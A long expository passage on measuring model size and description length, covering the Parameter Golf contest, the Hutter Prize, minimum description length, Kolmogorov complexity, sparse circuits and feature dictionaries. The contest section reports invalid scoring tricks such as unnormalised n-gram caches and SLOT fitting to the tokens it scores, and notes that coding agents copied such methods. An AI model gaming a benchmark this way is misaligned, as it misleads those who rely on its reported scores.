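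Both numbers are less surprising given that the entry gave the table half the weight in each prediction. A table that assigned probability one to whatever came next would guarantee the correct token a probability of at least 0.5. That means a loss of at most one bit per token, or about 0.42 bits per byte, so a table that predicted nothing could have reached a score of 0.3922. Giving half the weight to a useless table can also worsen the score by at most 0.42. The corrected run's score worsened by 0.37, so this table was nearly useless once its probabilities added up to one. A table with fewer collisions, or one given less weight when it has little evidence, could do better.

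The organisers banned hashed n-gram caches altogether. When disallowing RoyiRa's entry, the organiser valerio-oai wrote that these caches "do not renormalize correctly" and look ahead to the correct token when mixing probabilities. Maio dates the ban to 27 March and describes it as retroactive. The ban put Maio's own cache entry, which scored 0.9642, in doubt on the day Maio published an article about the entry.

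This history casts doubt on the main exception in Paudel and Sheshappanavar's analysis, a form of n-gram table that falls back on shorter phrases when a long one is missing. They found that it was still worth 0.080 among the strong submissions, far more than any other technique. They had removed 48 scores below 0.9 as suspected leaks of the test text, but a score like Maio's 0.9642 would have stayed in. Every submission in the comparison scored below 1.10, so those with the table must have averaged below 1.02, which is better than any score OpenAI verified. At least part of the 0.080 therefore probably comes from invalid scores.

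### Learning from text after scoring it

OpenAI allowed models to learn from a passage during evaluation if they had already scored it. Submission 77 introduced a version that adapts a small set of add-on weights to each document. The program scores a chunk of text with the current weights and records the result, then trains the add-on weights on that chunk and moves to the next one. At the end of the document, it discards the changes to those weights.

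This meets both conditions for a valid score, because every prediction depends only on earlier text. Someone decoding the compressed text would already have that text and could repeat the training. The gain was modest at first. Near the end of the contest, a more elaborate form of adaptation helped bring the best verified score from 1.061 to 1.058. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe that form as adapting to the whole test text before scoring it. The rules forbade this, so their description is probably imprecise.

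A method called SLOT shows how much it matters whether fitting comes before or after scoring. SLOT leaves the trained weights unchanged and fits a small correction to each window of text during evaluation. In its standard form, it fits the correction to the same tokens it then scores. Maio added SLOT and a few smaller changes to a network that had scored 1.1229 in March, and it reached 0.7406 with 48 fitting steps per window. One run with 64 steps scored 0.6633, but it was fitting 1,536 numbers to 96 tokens, and Maio decided not to submit it.

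Nearly all of SLOT's advantage came from having access to the answers, since it disappeared when Maio fitted the correction only to tokens that the program had already scored. Maio reports an improvement of 0.017 for this restricted method, compared with 0.366 for the standard form, but the scores given are 1.1775 with the restricted method and 1.1602 without it, which would make it slightly harmful. No score below 1.0 reached the verified leaderboard.

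Even when adaptation is valid, a size budget based on the file omits the add-on weights, which are part of the model while it is answering. A ledger should list how large these weights can grow and what they learn from. An auditor who wants to reproduce one answer also needs all the text the model has adapted to since its last reset.

### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize, an older text-compression contest, enforces the same two conditions without having to state them. Entrants compress a fixed one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia, and their program has to restore it exactly. If a model's probabilities added up to more than one, or if it needed to see a token before predicting it, the decoder would fail to rebuild the file.

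The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompressor as well as the compressed text. The contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, gives the size to beat as 109,685,197 bytes, or about 0.88 bits per byte of original text, including the program. Programs must run in under 50 hours with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. The detailed rules also add the length of any command-line options a program needs. Pretrained weights count too. One entry, *cmix-obias*, includes a small pretrained network whose weights take 23,002 bytes.

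Adding the program's size to that of the compressed text also removes the reward for memorising. An entrant who stores a sentence in the program makes the compressed text smaller but the program larger. In Parameter Golf, file size was capped but did not affect the score. Spare bytes could in principle have held pieces of the test text, so the contest needed a separate rule against training on it in advance.

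The Hutter Prize and the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which use the same Wikipedia extract, both leave some code out of the total. Hutter Prize entrants may submit zipped source code, in which case the compiler and its standard libraries are not counted. The benchmark counts dictionaries, configuration files and any library that is not normally part of Windows. That boundary is clearer than "within reason", although it depends on what Microsoft includes in Windows.

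### Rules that worked and decisions left to people

The size limit held up well, and even RoyiRa's disallowed entry met it. The problems were with the score, and simple checks would have caught many of them. A reviewer can pick a few random positions and check that the program's probabilities for all possible next tokens sum to 1. The reviewer can also change one token in the test text and rerun the program, which should leave every prediction up to and including that position unchanged. According to Maio, a test of this kind had already exposed standard SLOT. OpenAI also reran every entry on the record leaderboard before accepting it.

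Other decisions needed someone to read the code. The CaseOps tokeniser replaces capital letters with lower-case ones plus special markers. It was acceptable because the markers preserve the original text and the entry still used the original byte count to calculate its score. Dropping the capitals would have made the text easier to predict, and a wrong byte count would have changed the score. Another entry rounded its weights using sample text, which could have brought in outside data. Its author had the trained model generate the sample, and OpenAI accepted this after careful review. In the last week, entrants were still correcting an error in how evaluation code handled the start of each document.

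Such reading was difficult because OpenAI received hundreds of submissions on some days. When an invalid method produced a striking score, other people's coding agents sometimes copied it. OpenAI built a bot to flag entries for human review, and volunteers wrote their own checkers. In April, one volunteer's checker examined AnirudhRahul's corrected version of the n-gram program. It classified the program as a purely neural model with no n-gram cache and recommended accepting it, although the folder's name included "Ngram".

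## Description length and the choice of language

A limit on file size is a rough limit on description length. Its reference language, meaning the programming language and library that the measure treats as free, is whatever the contest leaves out of the total. File size says nothing about how well a model fits its data, so Parameter Golf needed a separate score for that. The minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978, measures size and fit in the same unit. According to Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one with the smallest

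L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. Their sum is the length of a two-part code, which describes the hypothesis first and then the data.

Suppose 1,000 points are labelled as inside or outside a circle, and 20 of the labels are wrong. A small language for writing rules has 16 symbols (the ten digits, x, y, +, ×, < and an end mark), so each symbol takes 4 bits. The rule x×x+y×y<25 has ten symbols and an end mark, so it takes 44 bits. The rule matches 98% of the labels, so encoding a label takes 0.03 bits if it agrees with the rule and 5.6 bits if it disagrees. All 1,000 labels together take 141 bits.

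| Hypothesis | L(H) | L(D\|H) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so list every label | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One straight cut, x<3, right for 80% | 16 | 722 | 738 |
| The circle, right for 98% | 44 | 141 | 185 |
| The circle and a list of its 20 exceptions | 244 | 0 | 244 |

The last hypothesis fits perfectly but scores worse than the plain circle because naming each exception takes 10 bits. The code also uses 28 bits for the expression x×x+y×y, which a count of fitted parameters leaves out.

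### Predicting each item from the earlier ones

L(D|H) follows from the probabilities that the hypothesis gives to the data. L(H) is harder to settle, because somebody has to choose a way of writing hypotheses down. For a neural network the obvious choice, listing the weights, gives absurdly large totals. A predictive code (researchers call it prequential) avoids the list. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained model and repeat three steps:

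1. The sender encodes the next label with the model's current prediction.
2. The receiver decodes the label with an identical copy of the model.
3. Both train their copies on everything sent so far.

At the end the receiver has the labels and can train the same final model, although nobody ever sent a weight.

Suppose a model with one parameter predicts "yes" with probability (number of yeses so far + 1) / (number of labels so far + 2). If all the labels are yes, the predictions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Eight labels then have a combined probability of 1/9 and take 3.2 bits to encode, and 1,000 labels take about 10. With hindsight, the rule "always yes" would have taken none. The 10 extra bits, called the regret, are needed because the model has to learn the rule from the data. If half of 1,000 labels are yes and half no, the regret is about 5 bits. Grünwald shows that for well-behaved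 statistical models, the regret is roughly half of log₂ n bits per parameter for n examples. That is 5 bits per parameter for 1,000 examples and 10 for a million, however many digits the computer stores for each parameter.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed how much the choice of code matters for neural networks. They priced the labels of two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photos of CIFAR-10, for a receiver who already has the images:

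| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| List the labels | 199 | 166 |
| Send 32-bit weights, then the labels | Over 8,600 | Over 428,000 |
| Send compressed weights, then the labels | Over 400 | Over 14,000 |
| Predictive code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The networks differ from row to row, but these differences are far too small to explain the gaps. When their weights are encoded, these networks do worse than no model at all, but with the predictive code they compress the MNIST labels almost fiftyfold.

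Blier and Ollivier's code gives a single length for the labels and the model together. Researchers often use the regret to estimate how much of that length is due to the model. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this estimate in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* but describe it as not rigorous. It is the difference between two upper limits, which need not itself be an upper limit. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, have since given the estimate more support for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. They proved that for such networks the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, under a code based on how likely the training procedure is to produce them. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, the regret also had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error.

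Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that predictive codes describe the exact training data, so their length grows with the dataset even after the model has stopped learning. In requential coding, a student model generates candidate training examples from a shared random seed, and a stronger teacher model picks which ones the student trains on. The message records only the picks. A pick adds very little to the message when teacher and student agree, so the code's length comes mostly from what the student still has to learn. For language models trained with a good balance of model size and data, the code is about one bit long per parameter. Among models with equal loss, the larger ones had shorter codes, so a cap on parameters would have ruled out the models that were simplest by this measure.

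A short code of either kind does not help a reader understand the model. The receiver has to repeat the whole training run to recover the model, and ends up with the same large set of weights.

### Precise numbers, large tables and frozen networks

The two codes treat the hiding places in earlier sections differently:

| | Two-part code | Predictive code |
|---|---|---|
| Very precise number | Pays for every digit, unless a short formula generates them | Pays for whatever the model fails to predict |
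| Large table | Pays for every row, less any pattern in them | Pays for the data that filled the rows |
| Frozen network | Pays in full, unless the reference language includes it | Pays nothing if both sides have it at the start |

Boué's 400-bit parameter doesn't shorten the description of the list under either code. The two-part code uses 400 bits for the parameter, as many as the list itself takes. In the predictive code, the formula can't predict the next value from the earlier ones, so each value takes its full eight bits.

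The puzzle table in TRM, the small recursive model, has very different description lengths under the two codes. Listing its numbers takes about 14 billion bits. A predictive code never needs much more than about 24 million bits, the size of the example pairs behind the table, because the sender can always list those pairs instead.

The predictive code does not count frozen networks at all. Yang and colleagues let the sender and receiver share the architecture, the initial weights, the training method and its settings, and the unlabelled inputs before the first message. If the initial weights are random, leaving them out makes little difference, because a short seed can generate them. If they come from a pretrained network, the code also leaves out everything that network learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) accordingly describes the predictive code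 as measuring a dataset's information relative to a learning algorithm. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take 208 bits if the receiver already has the 7.6-billion-parameter base model. Otherwise, the message needs about another 120 billion bits, at 16 bits per weight.

### How much of a result lies in the probe

Researchers who study frozen networks use this limitation to try to determine how much of a linear probe's accuracy comes from the frozen features and how much from what the probe learned during its own training.

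Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, measure what the probe can learn without help from the features. Suppose the probe sorts words into nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The tester gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then trains the same kind of probe on these labels. A probe that does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones can memorise, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the features. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

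Description-length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced in 2020, scores a probe by the length of a code for the labels, for instance a predictive code. Suppose probes on two encoders both end up 97% accurate on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The labels might take 150 bits with the first encoder, whose probe is accurate after a few dozen examples, and 450 bits with the second, whose probe needs hundreds because it has to learn more of the task itself. If each of the 500 distinct words in a text is randomly labeled yes or no, the labels must take at least 500 bits on average, since no encoder has information about the random assignments.

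Blier and Ollivier had earlier run a similar comparison with whole networks. Under ordinary training, a network with three hidden layers of 200 units can memorise random labels for the MNIST digits. They instead trained it to minimise a total description length that included the bits needed to describe its weights. With random labels, the total settled at the number of bits needed to list the labels directly, and the weights held no information. With the true labels, the total was well below that, and about half of it was information in the weights.

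More recent measures apply the same idea to any training run, including one that starts from a pretrained model. Excess description length, as Yang and colleagues summarise it, is the predictive code length minus the model's loss on test data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* treats it as a measure of the generalisable information that training absorbed. Yang and colleagues subtract the final model's loss on the training labels instead, so they need no test set. All these methods separate the encoder's contribution from that of what people trained on top of it. None of them counts the encoder's size, so a component ledger still needs a separate row for it.

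### Networks trained to be short

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimize the length of a two-part code. Their networks are graphs of units that read one symbol at a time and predict the next. The part of the code that describes the network, with length L(H), covers the number of units, each unit's type, activation function and bias, and the connections. It writes each weight as a fraction, with a sign bit followed by the numerator and the denominator. A weight of 0.1, or 1/10, therefore takes fewer bits than the smaller weight 0.02234, or 1117/50,000. The ordinary L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and L2 adds up their squares, so both penalize 0.02234 less than 0.1, regardless of how many digits each takes to write.

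The tasks are artificial languages with known probabilities. In Dyck-1 every opening bracket has a matching closing one, and in Dyck-2 there are two kinds of bracket. For each language the researchers had a "golden" network that matches the true probabilities, or very nearly does. They put one copy of it into a population of random networks and ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes networks at random and keeps those with better scores. If the score is a good one, the search should end with a network at least as good as the golden one. The gap in this table is how far the final network's loss on test strings was above the best possible:

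| Penalty | Dyck-1: size, gap | Dyck-2: size, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Golden network, for comparison | 113 bits, 0.0% | 579 bits, 0.0% |
| Description length | 113 bits, 0.1% | 327 bits, 2.0% |
| L1 | 753 bits, 7.5% | 1,629 bits, 16.1% |
| L2 | 1,140 bits, 10.7% | 2,248 bits, 21.3% |
| None, with a ceiling on size | 353 bits, 15.1% | 1,757 bits, 12.5% |

The networks in the last three rows fitted the training strings better than the true probabilities do, so they had learned chance patterns in the sample. They also assigned zero probability to some symbols that did occur.

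The Dyck-1 result is a little less impressive than it looks, because an earlier search that also minimised description length had found that golden network. It is unsurprising that a search using the same score would keep it. This concern doesn't apply to two other golden networks, which the researchers built by hand. For nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), the search cut the network from 967 bits to 431 with no loss on the test strings. For a fragment of English, it cut the network from 870 bits to 414, with a gap of 2.0%.

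Another experiment kept the architecture fixed and let the search change only weights and biases. L1's gap on Dyck-1 fell from 7.5% to 1.1%, and its network had 259 bits. L1 therefore did poorly in the first experiment mainly because the search could add units and connections, which barely increase the L1 penalty as long as their weights are small.

The Dyck-2 row doesn't quite support Abudy and colleagues' conclusion that description length selects perfect solutions over approximations. The shorter network takes 252 fewer bits to describe than the golden network, and encoding the training data with it takes only 9 more bits, so it gets the better score even though it predicts slightly worse. If the 9 bits grew in proportion to the data, the golden network would score better only with about 29 times as many training strings. With little data, a description-length score can favour a rule that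 is short and slightly wrong.

The method is also hard to apply to larger networks. Gradient descent, the standard way to train them, requires a score that changes smoothly with the weights, but the length of a fraction changes in jumps. When the researchers trained a 148-bit version of the Dyck-1 network by gradient descent, with L1, L2 or no penalty, its description grew to around 5,000 bits.

The encoding also counts few or no bits for some of a network's complexity. All the searches could use linear, ReLU and tanh units. For Dyck-2, the researchers added the functions that its golden network uses (floor, which rounds down, the remainder after division by 3, and a step function), along with units that multiply their inputs. Picking one function from a list of six takes about three bits, whatever the function does. The remainder after division by 3 was probably included because it suits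 this language so well. A network can store the open brackets as the digits of one number in base 3, with 1 for a round bracket and 2 for a square one. The remainder then gives the most recent bracket, and dividing by 3 and rounding down removes it. The description length also leaves out the digits of this number, which would take about 159 bits for 100 open brackets.

Every penalty in the comparison used the same list of functions, so the ranking is fair. But the figure of 327 bits depends on that list. Abudy and colleagues write that their method penalises "any form of information smuggling", which is true of information in the weights. However, a function that recognises Dyck-2 strings outright, if added to the list, would add no more bits than ReLU.

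### What the reference language contains

Kolmogorov complexity removes the list of functions and allows any program at all. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. It looks as if this depends on the programming language, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

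|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof is that anyone with a program in A can run it in B by first writing an interpreter for A in B. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on x, so the program in B is longer by at most that length. The same holds in the other direction.

An interpreter of 10,000 bits hardly matters for a file of a billion bits, but it is nearly 90 times the size of a 113-bit network. Grünwald makes the same point about small datasets, where the invariance theorem is of little use and the choice of hypothesis may depend on details of a language's syntax. Models under a size budget are usually small enough that the interpreter's length dominates.

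Anything built into the reference language adds few or no bits to a description that uses it. In the 16-symbol language, the circle rule takes 44 bits. If a symbol s, standing for x² + y², replaces the × symbol, the rule becomes s<25 and takes 20. Python already implements addition, so a Python program that adds two 10-digit numbers needs only the expression a+b. That is three characters, or 24 bits, less than a single 32-bit weight in any adder on AdderBoard. If the reference language is Python plus the 88-million-weight image encoder from the concept models, the constant that separates it from plain Python can be as large as the encoder, about 1.4 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. The theorem still holds, but with a constant that large it doesn't prevent the encoder's complexity from being left out of the description length.

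No program can compute K(x) for every x. Finzi and colleagues also recall Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any given proof system has a limit, and can't prove that a particular string's complexity is above that limit. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. An auditor can therefore show that a model's description is at most a certain length by producing one of that length, but can't prove that a sizeable model has no shorter description.

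### The objection that simplicity is relative

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, use this dependence to object to a popular explanation of why neural networks generalise even when they fit their training data perfectly, namely that training prefers simple models. They argue that a single model is simple only relative to a language, because an encoding that gives it a short description can be swapped for one that gives it a long description. Counting parameters doesn't avoid the problem, since a choice of parameters is itself a choice of encoding. They know of no theorem that links good generalisation to the simplicity of an individual model as firmly as the classical theory links it to the capacity of a class of models, meaning how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data.

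There are fewer than 2^(k+1) binary strings of at most k bits, so fewer than 2^(k+1) models can have descriptions that short. If a model chosen from such a small class fits a large sample well, the fit is unlikely to be luck. This argument depends only on the number of models, so, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, an equally small class of long, ugly models would have the same guarantee.

Defenders of description length have several replies. Grünwald argues that the choice of code is restricted. For comparing a finite number of model families, the refined version of the principle uses a code that performs as well as possible in the worst case, and its lengths don't depend on how the parameters are written. The code can also distinguish families with the same number of parameters. For example, two laws from psychology relate a stimulus to how strong it feels, one as a·x^b and the other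 as a·ln(x + b). In a study that Grünwald cites, researchers generated samples of four points from the logarithmic law, and the power law fitted them better 67% of the time. The power law is more flexible, so the refined code penalizes it more. This is a good answer for families of models, but it partly concedes the objection because it measures a family's capacity. Grünwald also accepts that some arbitrariness returns when there are infinitely many families to compare.

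*Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) avoids choosing a language for models by measuring how much information the past of a data sequence gives about its future. If a model with a fixed number of parameters generates the sequence, this information grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, at a rate that reflects the number of parameters. The measure doesn't depend on an encoding that someone could manipulate, but it describes the source of the data and doesn't measure the size of a model that someone proposes to use.

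Another reply is that a bound on generalisation holds in any language, provided that the designers fixed the language before they saw the data. A poor choice only makes the bound weaker. In the earlier example of a circle with a 32-bit threshold and 1,000 training points, the bound allowed an error about 13 percentage points above the training error. If the language needs another 1,000 bits to express the circle, the bound allows 60 percentage points, which is useless. With a million training points, the two figures fall to 0.4 and 1.9, so the choice of language matters much less. Sterkenburg and colleagues grant that such bounds can be informative, but answer that a bound is tight only if the models that fit happen to be short in the chosen language, and that this assumption about the problem needs its own defence. They discuss a few possible defences, including that the world is simple,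 which they doubt helps much, and that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns to find.

The dependence on language seems less of a defect when the budget is meant to help a reader, because a description is easier for someone who already knows its concepts. A cardiologist can take "ejection fraction" as one symbol, while a patient may need a paragraph. The reference language should therefore consist of what the intended reader knows, rather than whatever the designer's software happens to import. A tester can check this by asking readers to use each term.

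### Declaring a library

In practice this means stating description length together with a declared library, a fixed list of the functions, tables and networks whose length the measure does not count. Description length is then a conditional complexity, like K(h|A) in the earlier bound on generalisation, with the library in place of the architecture A. Finzi and colleagues define a similar quantity for data given an existing model.

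The amount of structure left to learn from data can depend heavily on what else the model is given. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A risk model that receives only the simulated prices has a great deal to learn from them. If it also receives the program's source code, the structure left to learn can shrink to almost nothing, although the prices are the same.

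A declared library is easiest to defend if people fixed it before the task and use it for many others. The symbol s saves 24 bits each time a rule uses x² + y², but its definition takes at least 28 bits. An entry that serves one rule therefore saves nothing overall, while one that serves 50 rules saves over 1,000 bits. An auditor can test an entry in a real library by removing it, rewriting the model without it and recording how much longer the model gets. If one entry accounts for most of the saving on a single task, as the remainder function may for Dyck-2, its definition should count as part of the model. Reporting the total both with and without the library also helps, because the 13-number system is 208 bits long by one count and 120 billion by the other.

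### Charging for running time

Description length ignores how long a program runs, so a short program that runs for a long time is another way to meet a limit on description length without making a model easier to understand. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training method are both short to write down, so a short program that repeats the training can describe the finished network, whose weights take up megabytes. The description is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone understand why the network moved a bishop.

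Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds a charge for time. It is the smallest value of

length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it runs)

Kt adds one bit for each doubling of the running time. The networks in *NeuronSeek*, which store a function in the number of times they repeat a block, therefore have a high Kt, because 2⁴⁰⁰ repeats add 400 bits. For ordinary models, running time adds very little. TRM's 16 rounds of computation add only 4 bits more than one round, though a person tracing them has 16 times as much to do. Even a training run of 10²³ operations adds only about 76 bits, so AlphaZero's network would still count as simple under Kt.

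Finzi and colleagues instead set a hard limit T on running time. Among the programs that finish within T, they pick the one that gives the shortest two-part code for the data. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, the structure that an observer with this much computing power can learn. The remaining bits of the code are the data's time-bounded entropy, which is noise to that observer.

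Their experiment with cellular automata shows the difference from Kolmogorov complexity. An elementary automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that all update by the same rule. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits identify any of them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates:

| Rule | What the models learned | Structure | Noise |
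|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The full pattern, quickly | Little | Little |
| 30 | Nothing | None | As much as possible |
| 54 | More and more as training went on | Much | Some |

All three are about equally simple by Kolmogorov's measure, because a short program can apply any of the rules 48 times. But they differ greatly for an observer who doesn't find that program or can't run it within the limit.

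Nobody can search all the programs that finish within T, so the published values are estimates from neural networks. One method takes the area under the training curve above the final loss, which amounts to the regret. The other, requential coding, is more rigorous and usually gives a figure several times smaller. The two tend to rank datasets similarly, though Finzi and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed. Like Bialek's measure, epiplexity describes data, so an auditor can't use it alone to determine whether a particular model is small. But a budget could include a similar time limit by requiring a description from which the intended reader can work out an answer within a stated number of steps. The short program that retrains AlphaZero would not meet that requirement.

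## Measuring the size of an explanation of a trained network

When a network is too large to read, researchers often look for a small explanation of it, such as a circuit with few connections, a short list of active features or a handful of components, and report how few parts the explanation has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this count parsimony and warn that it is hard to define. It isn't always clear what counts as one part, and simple and complex parts count the same, as with tree nodes. An explanation with few parts can therefore still hide complexity in what each part means.

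### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They gradually kept fewer until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many places.

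The researchers next looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. They used a pruning algorithm to search for the fewest nodes that still reach a set level of performance. A node is a neuron or a channel that carries one number into or out of a layer, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The algorithm deletes a node by fixing it at its average value over the training text.

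The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code about equally well. A dense model is one whose weights are almost all nonzero. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the circuit's task, while freezing only the circuit badly damaged that performance.

Some of the 16-fold difference probably comes from how the edges are counted. The algorithm deletes nodes rather than single edges, and in a dense model nearly every possible edge between the remaining nodes is nonzero. If 30 nodes feed 30 others, that makes 900 edges, even if most hardly matter. But a reader can't tell in advance which of the 900 to ignore, so the comparison still seems reasonable.

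The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, so Gao and colleagues expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The model did fail on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count.

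### What the edge count leaves out

A component ledger for the string-closing circuit shows how much a reader needs besides the nine edges:

| Item | Size | In the edge count? |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in the circuit | 9 | Yes |
| Other edges of the same neurons and attention channels | 32 | No |
| Constants that replace the deleted nodes | One number per node | No |
| Descriptions of what the nodes respond to | One for each of 12 nodes | No |

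The 32 other edges play no part in this task but may matter on other text, where some of the nodes also respond to other things. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day describing each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they seemed simple. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

Counting nonzero weights also omits their positions. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a wider model predicted code better and had smaller circuits, but it also had more places where each nonzero weight could be. Recording the positions takes about 8 bits per nonzero weight if one weight in 100 is nonzero, and about 11 bits if one in 1,000 is.

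Sparsity also reduces capability, since sparser models predict code less well than denser ones with the same total number of parameters. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best models. To explain an existing dense model, they train a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. A circuit in the sparse model explains the dense one only through these bridges, which the edge count leaves out.

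Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have a meaning across all kinds of text, without choosing a task first. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Set one weight to zero and record where in the text the model's predictions change most.
2. Give those passages to a language model, which writes 100 candidate Python functions. Each returns yes or no for every position in a text.
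3. Restore the weight only where the function returns yes. This should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the function returns no should recover at most 25%.

A function that returns yes at more than half of all positions doesn't qualify. The researchers then tested each weight's best function on ten samples of text that the language model had not seen. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

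| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a standard dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each model have no reliable description by this test. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models do have one. A function that passes describes only when a weight matters, so the reader still has to work out what the weight does in those cases. Some of the functions are lists of specific tokens, and because the score doesn't penalise length, a long list could pass by serving as a lookup table.

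### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations, the numbers a layer produces, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a list of numbers that, ideally, corresponds to one concept. Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how accurately it reproduces the activations and how few features it uses at once.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to count bits instead. They treat an explanation as a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the active features for each token and, once, the dictionary needed to decode them. The cost per token is at most about

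k · (B + log₂ D)

where k is the number of active features, B the precision of each feature's strength in bits, and D the number of features in the dictionary. For one published dictionary for GPT-2, an early language model, k is 65, B is 7 and D is 25,000, which gives 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, though the dictionary version loses some detail.

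If the only goal were to have few active features, the best dictionary would have one entry for every possible 128-token text, so that only one feature was active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this dictionary needs 13,993 bits per token, but they multiply B by log₂ D where their formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is more than the published dictionary needs but fewer than sending the activations would take. The decisive objection is that the dictionary would have more than 10⁶⁰⁰ entries.

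An ordinary dictionary is large too. The GPT-2 dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. It saves about 3,970 bits per token, so the total savings exceed its size after about 39,000 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the dictionary is counted only once, so its size matters little for a large dataset. Its size matters a great deal to someone explaining a single prediction, because the 65 active features alone contain about 50,000 numbers.

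Including the dictionary can change which one is best. Suppose that a dictionary with a million features could reproduce the same activations with 50 active features per token:

| | 25,000 features | 1 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per token | 65 | 50 |
| Bits per token to list them | 1,405 | 1,347 |
| Bits to store the dictionary | 154 million | 6.1 billion |

The larger dictionary is better on the first two measures. But it saves only 58 bits per token, so its total is lower only for descriptions of more than about 100 million tokens. If it needed 55 active features instead of 50, it would still have fewer active features than the smaller one but would take more bits per token, so its total would be higher for a description of any length.

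Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained dictionaries of different sizes, all with the same error, on handwritten digits. Very large dictionaries stored near-copies of whole digits, and very small ones used dots and fragments. A medium-sized dictionary gave the shortest descriptions, and its features looked like pen strokes that many digits share.

Counting active features also rewards splitting them needlessly. Suppose a dictionary has features A and B, each present 10% of the time, independently. Replacing them with three features, "A only", "B only" and "both", lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If A and B instead appear together 8% of the time, splitting lowers the description length to 0.69 bits, so the extra feature is worth having.

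The result also depends on what counts as one feature. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups the entries of a dictionary into blocks and counts active blocks. A block can represent a concept that varies continuously, such as the direction of the light in a photo. In a test with known concepts, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each concept, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which split the concepts into pieces.

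Counting blocks creates a new loophole, because a larger block reproduces the activations better but still counts as one. Fel and colleagues used description length to choose the block size. For DINOv3, an image model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single features, and most concepts took up two to four dimensions.

### Components of the weights

Features describe what a layer produces, but not the weights that produce it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the weights themselves into components. The components have to add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple. The ideal cost for one input is the sum, over the components it uses, of

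log₂ C + α · r

Here C is the number of components, and log₂ C is the number of bits needed to name one. The rank r measures how much a component does, and is the sum of the ranks of its matrices across all layers. A matrix of rank one detects a single pattern in its input and adds a single pattern to its output. The designer chooses α, the weight given to each unit of rank.

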